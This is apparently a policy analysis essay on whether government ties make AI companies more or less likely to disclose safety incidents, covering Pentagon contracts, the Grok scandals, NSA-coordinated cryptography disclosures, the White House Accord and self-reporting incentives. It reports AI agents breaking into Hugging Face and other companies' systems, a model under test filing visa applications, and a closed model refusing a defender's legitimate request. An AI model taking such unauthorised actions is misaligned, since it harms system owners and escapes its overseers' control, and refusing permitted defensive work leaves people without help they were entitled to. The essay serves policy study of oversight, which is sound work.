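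Even a rejected draft shows what the customer wanted. Heidy Khlaaf told the outlet that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards. There are good reasons to want fewer refusals, since a military planner who asks about explosives is usually doing a job, and the public health agency's trouble with Claude shows how refusals can obstruct an agency's work. But a contract that counted refusals as faults would also affect incident reporting. The supplier would hear about every request its model wrongly refused, because users would complain, but might never hear about harmful requests the model carried out.

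### Two Grok scandals

Elon Musk's xAI continued to gain federal business after two widely publicised safety incidents. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X, xAI's social network. xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a faulty software update. On 14 July the Pentagon announced agreements with xAI and three competitors.

Officials must have started preparing the four companies' agreements long before Grok's outburst, so xAI's award may not have been a reward, even though the dates make it look like one. They did go ahead with xAI's agreement six days after the outburst. Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former AI centre, was unimpressed by a defence official's answers to DefenseScoop about testing the four companies' models. He thought the official should have said plainly that the department would work closely with each company to understand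 its tests.

By contrast, Wired reported in August 2025 that a civilian agency, the General Services Administration, had been about to offer Grok to federal agencies but dropped the plan after the antisemitic posts. Wired later reported that the White House had told the agency to restore xAI, and on 25 September the agency announced that federal bodies could buy Grok for 42 cents each. The incident seems to have delayed the deal by some weeks.

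The second scandal began around the New Year, when people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women, and in some cases children, which spread on X. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January 2026, and California's attorney general and the European Commission opened their own later that month. On the day Ofcom acted, Hegseth announced that Grok would soon run on the Pentagon's networks. Shortly afterwards, GenAI.mil, a military platform with roughly 3 million users, carried a tailored version of xAI's tools, according to Gizmodo.

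On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified systems, including SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator and frequent critic of both the Pentagon and Musk, complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual safeguards against misuse.

Foreign regulators and California's attorney general treated the images as a possible breach of the law, while the Pentagon continued to buy. Ofcom enforces rules on what appears on X, whereas the Pentagon wants tools for its staff, who would use a separate version of Grok. An official could reasonably decide that a scandal about images on a social network mattered little for software that summarises military documents. But a company that watched both reactions would conclude that it could go through a public scandal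 without losing a defence contract.

Neither scandal shows whether the government punishes companies for disclosing incidents, because Grok posted its output publicly on X and xAI could not have kept either incident quiet.

### Has an incident cost any company federal work?

No AI developer is known to have permanently lost a federal contract over a safety incident. xAI came closest when it lost weeks with the General Services Administration. OpenAI's discount agreement with the same agency was due to start on 1 October 2026, a week after the Medicare breach became public. Google was among the eight companies with Pentagon agreements for classified systems, and its Gemini model broke into three companies that same May. The Pentagon presumably didn't know about these intrusions when it signed, but federal agencies announced no penalties after Google confirmed them.

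Agencies can also punish a supplier without announcing it, by ordering less or choosing a competitor next time. The company's sales staff would notice, but outsiders would not, because contract registers record only the purchases an agency makes.

On the public record, the US government has not penalized developers for incidents. This removes the main reason the worked example gave for why a federal customer would make a company quieter. But the government has not visibly punished concealment either. OpenAI kept quiet about its agents' use of the German wiki, and Google said nothing about its May intrusions until a newspaper asked. Neither is known to have lost federal business over it. If a federal tie brings no penalty for incidents or for hiding them, it gives a company no new reason either to disclose incidents or to stay silent.

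### Coercion or ordinary bargaining?

Companies may draw a broader lesson from Anthropic's treatment than the facts of the dispute support. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared being punished in a similar way without any prior finding against them. In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. These employees work on the models and would be among the first to notice an incident.

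Even a small perceived risk of punishment can discourage disclosure when the possible loss is very large. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is at least ten times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement. Suppose a company thinks a public incident report might provoke the same reaction and cost it $2 billion. In the worked example, silence is cheaper if the expected penalty for disclosure is just over $4 million, so the company would keep quiet if it put the chance of that reaction at slightly more than 1 in 500.

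Anthropic was asking for a court order, so it had reason to present its losses as large, and its later results were much better than the warning implied. But Lin had suspended the broadest measures in March, so nobody knows how much they would have cost the company if they had stayed in force.

The opposing view is that the dispute was a failed negotiation. The Pentagon wanted unrestricted use, Anthropic wouldn't sell it, and competitors would. Buyers often reject sellers' terms, and a seller who makes the dispute public can expect the buyer to become less friendly. On this view, other developers learned only that the Pentagon won't accept a supplier's veto, which has nothing to do with reporting incidents. Two cases give this view some support. Anthropic disclosed its models' intrusions in the summer of 2026 while it was still in court against the Pentagon. Musk quarrelled publicly with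 Trump in June 2025, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's companies' government contracts, but xAI won its Pentagon agreement the following month.

The bargaining view explains why the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but not the government's other measures. A disappointed buyer doesn't usually order every other agency to stop buying or forbid its contractors to deal with the seller. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels but used a rarely invoked security law instead. Coercion better describes these wider measures, even if the Pentagon was sincerely worried about a supplier having a veto.

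The coercion targeted a company that refused a demand and argued about it in public. It would discourage incident reports mainly if suppliers could not predict which public statements officials would treat as hostile. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. If the full court agrees, a supplier that angers the Pentagon with an incident report would at least hear the accusation and be able to answer it before losing any business.

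## Should a government hear of a danger before the public?

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The companies had told the US government before they told the public. They had to choose whom to tell, as they would after a safety incident, though this was not one because no model had escaped its limits or harmed anyone. They acknowledged that the government had helped them decide what to publish. AI companies rarely acknowledge such help.

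### The cryptography statement

In their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on its website, the companies said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the affected algorithms. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

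The government had gone public three days earlier. On 2 December the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting systems now in use, and that these discoveries, together with quantum computers, posed a "significant threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other agencies said the same day that the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". Both descriptions can be true because hostile states already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a weakness that nobody can exploit today may still expose today's secrets.

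The NSA's warning confused the public, partly because Anthropic had published an unrelated and impractical attack on some post-quantum methods two days earlier, and many people mixed up the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger, and that cryptocurrency prices plunged. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cleared up some of the confusion on 3 December, when its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He too saw no immediate threat, and said that questions about the secrecy were "for NSA".

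Officials may have heard something more worrying than the public did. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking privately with the administration since the summer. The companies told officials they had not cracked encryption but now plausibly could with enough computing power. That is compatible with "no immediate threat", but a bank choosing equipment to last ten years would want to know it.

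A company with no government ties might also have kept the methods secret. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two new attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme and the other on a simplified version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. By December, the findings did affect systems in use, which is enough to explain why Anthropic published less. This explains the missing discovery dates less well, because knowing the month of a discovery would hardly help an attacker but would let outsiders work out how long the government knew before they did.

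### The request to stop

The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The New York Times reported this on 3 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). A Reuters story, published in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, adds that Google had paused too. Reuters's sources said that Google's research nearly stopped in November and that Anthropic had held back since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

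The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause, and it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters's sources are right, Anthropic had by then been holding back such research for at least a month at the NSA's request. Anthropic may have cited Goldwasser to register its disagreement. Even so, the silence about the pause is better evidence than the missing technical details that a government tie makes companies less open, because disclosing a pause doesn't reveal a method of attack.

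*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports holding back details when a discovery threatens systems in use, because people need time to assess the danger and respond. Goldwasser objects, however, to slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a method because many people have publicly tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, which supports that doubt. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though many cryptographers without one would say the same.

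Officials can reasonably reply that nobody can steal an attack that doesn't exist yet. A pause makes sense if theft is much more likely than independent discovery and defenders use the extra time, but less sense if a foreign laboratory is only a few months behind.

### How researchers usually disclose a flaw

Security researchers have a standard way to handle dangerous findings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, gives them a set time to do it, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The private period keeps attackers from using the flaw before a repair exists. The deadline puts pressure on a manufacturer that would rather not pay for the repair. That pressure doesn't always work. Microsoft didn't fix its logon flaw even after CyberArk described it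 publicly.

A weakness in an algorithm is much harder to handle this way, because no single manufacturer can repair it. Every bank, browser and phone that uses the algorithm has to replace it, and the NSA warned that some hardware may be impossible to update. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more engineers than most organisations, expect to finish updating their own systems in the first half of 2027. The NCSC wants Britain's highest-priority systems updated by the end of 2030. Publishing the attack after 90 days would therefore expose many people who had not had time to switch.

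Waiting to tell the public is also dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that a hostile state discovers the weakness or steals knowledge of it. The chance that it has the weakness is then 14 per cent after three months, 46 per cent after a year and 71 per cent after two years. Secrecy can give defenders time to prepare, but only if they know they need to.

In this case they could start work without the details, because post-quantum methods are the remedy whichever algorithm is weak. In its guidance, the NSA told operators of sensitive networks to remove several older methods, including some that websites commonly use. Withholding the algorithm's name therefore did less harm than it would have if the repair had depended on it.

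### When the first recipient has spies

Coordinated disclosure is based on the assumption that whoever hears of a flaw first wants it fixed. A software manufacturer has no use for a flaw in its own product, but an agency that eavesdrops on foreigners can use one, so it may prefer to leave the flaw in place.

The NSA has kept dangers from the public before. In the 1970s, IBM researchers working on a cipher for the US government discovered a powerful way to break codes, later known as differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened their cipher against it. IBM's Don Coppersmith explained in 1994 that, after talks with the NSA, they kept the method secret to preserve an American advantage. Users of other ciphers remained exposed without knowing it. Two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the method and published it in 1990. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA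 had also exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years, and told Microsoft only after losing control of the tool that used it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack used the flaw to lock computers around the world that had not installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

The NSA behaved better in December 2026. It addressed its warning to the operators and suppliers of sensitive US networks, but published it, so anyone could act on it. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than the companies expected. An agency that wanted to keep the weaknesses for itself would have said nothing, because they become less useful for spying each time an organisation replaces the older methods. The NSA may still be able to read messages sent by organisations that are slow to change, many of which will be outside the United States, but the published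 warning was available to them too.

China has gone furthest in requiring companies to tell the state early. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a company that learns of a security flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also forbid anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry shares the reports with bodies connected to China's main civilian spy agency. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. That inference is based largely on timing, and hackers could have found more flaws for other reasons.

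In the Log4j case, the ministry penalised a company that had told someone else first. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, China's largest cloud provider, found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free program that records activity on millions of computers, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American nonprofit that maintains the program. The ministry learned of the flaw from another source 15 days later. It then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats. Alibaba Cloud said it had followed industry custom, had not realised the flaw's severity at first, and would improve its reporting.

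The engineer had done what coordinated disclosure recommends, and the ministry suspended a tie with his employer because of it. The penalty was mild and hurt Alibaba Cloud's standing more than its finances. But other Chinese companies could see that it would be safer to tell the ministry before, or at least at the same time as, the people who could repair the flaw. This is a much clearer example than any in the American record of a government tie changing whom companies tell, because the ministry gave late reporting as its reason for the suspension.

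The United States may be moving partly in the same direction. According to The Jerusalem Post, the NSA is considering requiring that it get a "first look" at significant findings from AI code-breaking work, and that people doing sensitive work of this kind hold security clearances. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. A first look could be harmless if the agency had to pass each finding to the affected companies soon afterwards. If it could keep findings indefinitely, the American rule would have the main fault of the Chinese one.

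### When the government knows and the company doesn't

Secrecy can also keep a developer from learning about its own model. Newsweek reported that a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. US forces were using Palantir's targeting system, Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

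His answer is believable. Anthropic can't access a model once the military has installed it, as Judge Lin found, so it has no logs to search. If Claude did contribute to the strike, Anthropic can't find the fault, fix it or warn other customers who use the model for similar work. A law requiring developers to report what they know would not help, because the Pentagon holds the records. The Pentagon had published no findings by late November.

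Anthropic's silence about Minab is therefore not evidence that it is hiding something. A company in this position may still benefit from not knowing, since it can't be blamed for concealing what it never learned. Checking whether Anthropic asked for the facts would test this. The Pentagon could give a developer's cleared staff a short account of what the model was asked to do and what it got wrong, without the location or the intelligence sources. Commanders have good reason to be careful even with that, because a list of errors can show an enemy how they choose targets. But a fault in a widely used model can recur in a hospital or a power company, and keeping it secret because of a war doesn't protect anyone there.

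### What others lose

Sam Altman defended the government's role in the cryptography case on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said who sees what, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". There is a good case for this. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters, and officials may know from secret intelligence that an enemy is close to the same discovery. In VandeHei's judgement, the NSA is also the only federal agency with the skill and staff to handle a sudden failure of encryption. Altman's company needs the government's goodwill, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

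The argument is weaker for people outside the United States. They use the same encryption, and they can't vote for the officials who decide when to warn them. Britain heard through classified channels because it is one of America's closest intelligence partners. Governments without such a relationship may have learned of the danger from a press release. OpenAI and Anthropic had paying customers in those countries but told only the US government about the danger.

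Independent experts also go without the details, so everyone else has fewer people to ask. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the US civilian standards, issued one statement without technical details and did not link to it from its home page. As he understands it, the specialists who know the facts are sworn to secrecy and would be cut off from further information if they spoke. He wrote on 4 December, before the companies' joint statement, but that statement did not name the algorithms either.

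### Terms that would make it safer

Most of these objections concern secrecy without limits, and the government could answer them without publishing an attack. A prompt public notice would help most. Since July 2025, Project Zero has published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. It lists the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but the technical details stay private. For cryptography, the notice could omit the algorithm and disclose only that a company had reported a serious finding, with the date of the report. Outsiders could then measure the delay, and the rumours of early December would have had less chance to spread.

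The deadline would have to suit the problem. The NSA could be required to justify continued secrecy every 90 days to someone with the power to overrule it, instead of publishing after 90 days. The middle of 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have replaced their own vulnerable systems, would be a sensible date to reconsider whether to name the algorithms.

A second recipient should have no use for the attack. That rules out the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's eavesdropping agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a better candidate because it belongs to the Commerce Department, and VandeHei reports that the companies briefed it on their progress. But it answers to the same president as the NSA, so a few outside cryptographers with the right to publish after the deadline would be a stronger check. Laws that keep companies' incident reports confidential raise a similar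 problem when only one agency reads the reports.

None of this justifies reporting ordinary containment failures to a spy agency first. When an AI agent breaks into a website, as in the Medicare case, the website's owner needs to know before anyone else because the owner can usually fix the weakness within days.

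## How do AI companies lobby after an incident?

After a government learns of an incident, it may write new rules, and companies try to influence them. Boeing won a waiver from a safety requirement that Congress had written after crashes of Boeing planes. AI companies had reason to lobby after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Comparing the companies' requests before and after that date helps show whether the attack changed what they wanted or only gave them a new argument for what they already wanted.

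### What companies wanted before July

On 2 June 2026, the day President Trump ordered a voluntary review system for advanced models, OpenAI published its own plan for federal oversight. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee the most capable models, whereas Trump had put the NSA in charge of evaluating their risks. The White House wrote in its fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them".

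OpenAI disagreed politely. Sam Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right", while Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the company would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to the Center, which already had a close relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic. Any company would prefer an examiner it knows, but there was also a public-interest argument for OpenAI's choice, since the Center, unlike the NSA, does no spying.

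A review published by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, describes the most important requirements in OpenAI's plan, including evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The reviewer objected that OpenAI presented these obligations as a simple list, although some depend on others. For instance, an auditor needs an agreed standard to audit against. OpenAI was proposing outside audits seven weeks before it admitted the attack.

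Companies had also taken sides on state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal rules that would override state ones. That June, Dario Amodei argued publicly against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about lawsuits. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would protect developers that had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed it. The bill's thresholds were so high that it would almost certainly not have protected OpenAI against a claim by Hugging Face or the Australian government. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps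 in legal liability remain, especially for model developers, so developers can benefit simply by keeping the law as it is.

Donors had also committed election money before July. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money, not the company's. The fund wants one national set of rules instead of separate state laws, and one of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stricter rules. The Hugging Face attack can't explain these donors' original choices, but it could explain a later change, such as a large donor abandoning Leading the Future, which would show up in the fund's federal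 filings.

### The open-weight letter

On 24 July, three days after OpenAI's admission, a group of companies published a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed it, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). OpenAI and Google added their names later. On 27 July, dozens of companies led by Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Anthropic did not sign the letter or join the alliance.

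The attack raised fears about open-weight models even though the models that attacked Hugging Face were not open-weight. Open-weight models are widely thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, so people feared that they would soon be able to do the same, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The companies already had reason to worry, because Axios had reported on 20 July that the administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models. They might have published a similar letter that month without the attack.

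The attack gave Nvidia and Hugging Face a new argument against banning open models. Hugging Face said it could detect the intrusion only by using a Chinese open-weight model, because a closed model had refused to help. Nvidia concluded that defenders need advanced AI that they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. This is a good reason to let defenders use capable models, although a developer of closed models could meet much of the need by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses less. Both companies would have opposed a ban even without the attack, because Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models and Hugging Face distributes the models.

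Anthropic also repeated its request for outside testing, which it had argued for since at least 2024. Amodei called for the government to test every model above a certain level of capability, open or closed, before release. He said he had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and would not support one. He wrote that whether open models carry more risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Amodei's statement is hard to reconcile with Yann LeCun's charge that the company wanted to regulate open models out of existence, though a strict test could still keep some of them off the market.

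By September, company leaders were also talking about slowing down. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that technology chiefs had suggested slowing development of the most advanced models to reduce the risk of losing control. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes Amodei as the industry's most prominent advocate of a slower pace. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

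The companies gave up little by making these statements. On 29 September, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so a delayed listing would not necessarily have slowed its research. A general slowdown would also help the leading companies keep their lead. A developer holding back a finished product while its rivals sold theirs would be much better evidence that the incidents had changed its priorities.

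### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the July letter, did not sign the accord.

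The text fits on one page. It begins by making each developer answerable for the safety of its own technology and for earning public trust. It then sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
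2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and promised to follow them either way. The Accord contains no stated penalty for a company that breaks its promises. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

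Mascellino connects the Accord's language about unintended access with the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed, so the incidents probably affected the wording. But the Accord required little that was new. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies had already adopted several of its practices. The leading developers also had controls like those in the first layer, though these had sometimes failed, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face attack. The checks by an internal team and an outside auditor could therefore add more than another promise to have controls.

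An auditor's usefulness depends on what the company lets it see. The Accord sets no minimum for access and does not require the auditor to publish anything, so a signatory could restrict its auditor as tightly as OpenAI restricted the outside review of the Hugging Face attack and still claim to have kept its promise.

The Accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and agreed on some. By 31 December they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review their compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

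Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline with an auditor who has not started work. The auditor may also arrive up to a month before the minimum standards exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's reviewer found a similar problem in OpenAI's June plan.

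### Does anyone have to report an incident?

The Accord requires a company to report incidents only to a committee of its own board. If OpenAI had followed every clause during the summer of 2026, its directors might have heard about the German wiki sooner, but the company could still have kept the matter from the wiki's owners, the government and the public.

The administration soon asked for more. In early October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. The task force responded by telling all AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any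 harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

Officials warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" but announced no new rule to back up the warning. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It did put Emil Michael in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. The next day, three federal agencies published practices, also voluntary, for handling incidents during training. The task force's 120 days run out in mid-February 2027.

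Michael, a Pentagon official, called Anthropic a "hostile party" in his memo supporting its designation as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic might hesitate to report its failures to an office he designed, especially while it is fighting that designation in court. It would have less reason to hesitate if another agency received the reports, or if the Pentagon could not use them in contract decisions. Michael may only be designing the system, and his experience buying AI could help him ask for useful information.

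The government changed its demands after the visa case faster than the companies had changed their requests after the July attack. Within about ten days of signing an agreement that did not require reporting, the administration was demanding immediate reports. It may have moved faster because the victim this time was a federal department.

### Self-policing or a first step?

Some people regard the Accord as a substitute for regulation. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu took this to mean Sacks considered the job done. At the signing, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Duball likewise concluded in *White House, major AI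 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would keep its self-regulatory approach.

This approach also has supporters outside the government. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation. Companies know their own models better than legislators do, and they can change a voluntary standard in weeks as those models improve.

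Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", and the sentence about future laws allows that reading. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump said the companies would be "policing each other". That would be a kind of enforcement, but nothing in the four layers lets one company inspect another.

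On the day the Accord was signed, one senator blocked a binding alternative, a bill for mandatory safety reviews. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote only if no senator objects, so the bill's failure does not show how many senators opposed it. The Accord took effect while Congress had no law ready to replace it.

The companies' next requests will show which interpretation is right. The signatories have promised to follow the four layers whatever Congress does, so a law containing only those layers should add little burden. A signatory that lobbied against such a law would be protecting its freedom to break the promise. Lobbying for the law, with penalties and a duty to report, would be good evidence for Amodei's description of the Accord as a start.

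### Who gains from each position?

Companies always lobby for their interests, so lobbying after an incident proves little. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, because it means that companies use fear of incidents to obtain rules that protect them from competitors. Three facts help to test that charge: whether the company held its position before the incident, what it gives up by holding that position, and who would bear the burden if the government agreed.

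| Position | Held before July 2026? | Cost to the company | Who would bear the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on open-weight models (Nvidia) | Yes | None | Developers of closed models, through competition |
| Government tests before release (Anthropic) | Yes, in a general form | Slower releases | All leading developers, and small ones most |
| Outside audits (OpenAI) | Yes | Fees and access to records | Small developers, if audits became compulsory |
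| Civilian oversight instead of the NSA (OpenAI) | Yes | A mild dispute with the White House | No particular competitor |
| Federal override of state laws (OpenAI) | Yes | None | People whom the state laws protect |
| The Accord (six companies) | In part | Little, since several practices existed | Only the six signatories |

The companies held most of these positions before the attack. This makes it less likely that the incidents changed anyone's mind, or that companies invented a danger in July to win new favours.

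Testing and audit requirements are the strongest evidence for the charge of capture, because they cost small companies proportionally more. A $5 million audit would equal about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's $17 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 10 per cent of the yearly revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. Large companies also get more chances to influence the details of the requirements. On 4 August, the White House discussed its review framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy.

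A testing rule that applied only above a high capability threshold would affect the leading companies first. If open-weight models are three to six months behind, Anthropic and OpenAI would have to submit models for testing that much earlier than their open-weight rivals. A start-up that built on someone else's tested model might never reach the threshold. Whether a testing rule favours large companies therefore depends on where the government sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

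The Accord fits this version of capture badly because it puts no burden on companies that did not sign, so it can't keep small competitors out of the market. It could still help the signatories by making binding rules seem less urgent, which would help their competitors too.

Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois bill is stronger evidence of a sincere position, because the bill would have protected Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Anthropic may have expected to gain a reputation for safety, which helps it sell to cautious customers, but it gave up a direct legal benefit. OpenAI's request to override state laws would relieve it of duties without requiring it to give anything up. A single national rule might still be better than many state ones if it were at least as strict.

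Meta's position appears to have changed the most. It refused to sign the European Union's code of practice in July 2025, then signed the Accord in September 2026. Between those dates, Meta's models broke into another company's systems, which may have influenced its decision to sign. The European code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to regulators and the Accord does not, so Meta accepted a much lighter commitment than the one it had refused. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all signed the European code's safety chapter in 2025. If any of them asked Congress for the same reporting deadlines in the United States, it would be asking for a duty that the Accord does not impose.

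## Can reporting rules make disclosure the safer choice?

A legal duty to report incidents changes a company's behavior only if reporting leaves it better off than keeping quiet. The obvious way to ensure this is to fine companies that don't report. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Harvard law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that a government can also reduce penalties for those who report their own violations, without weakening deterrence.

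Suppose a rule carries a fine of $1 million and inspectors catch one offender in ten. Breaking the rule then costs a company $100,000 on average. If the government charges companies that report themselves only $99,000, offenders do better to report, and the rule still deters about as many companies because breaking it costs almost as much as before. The government also needs fewer inspections. If 100 of 1,000 companies break the rule and report themselves, inspectors can randomly check 90 of the other 900 instead of 100 of the full 1,000, and a company that hides a violation still has a one in ten chance of getting caught. The inspections have to continue because without the risk of the larger fine, companies would have no financial reason to report themselves.

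A regulator can lower its own fine for a company that reports an incident, but it can't control how customers, courts and other departments respond. In the earlier example, a government relationship raised the cost of disclosure to $40 million, against $32 million for silence. If the government promised to ignore promptly reported incidents when awarding contracts, but still counted those exposed by someone else, disclosure would cost $20 million and silence would still cost $32 million, so the relationship would favour disclosure.

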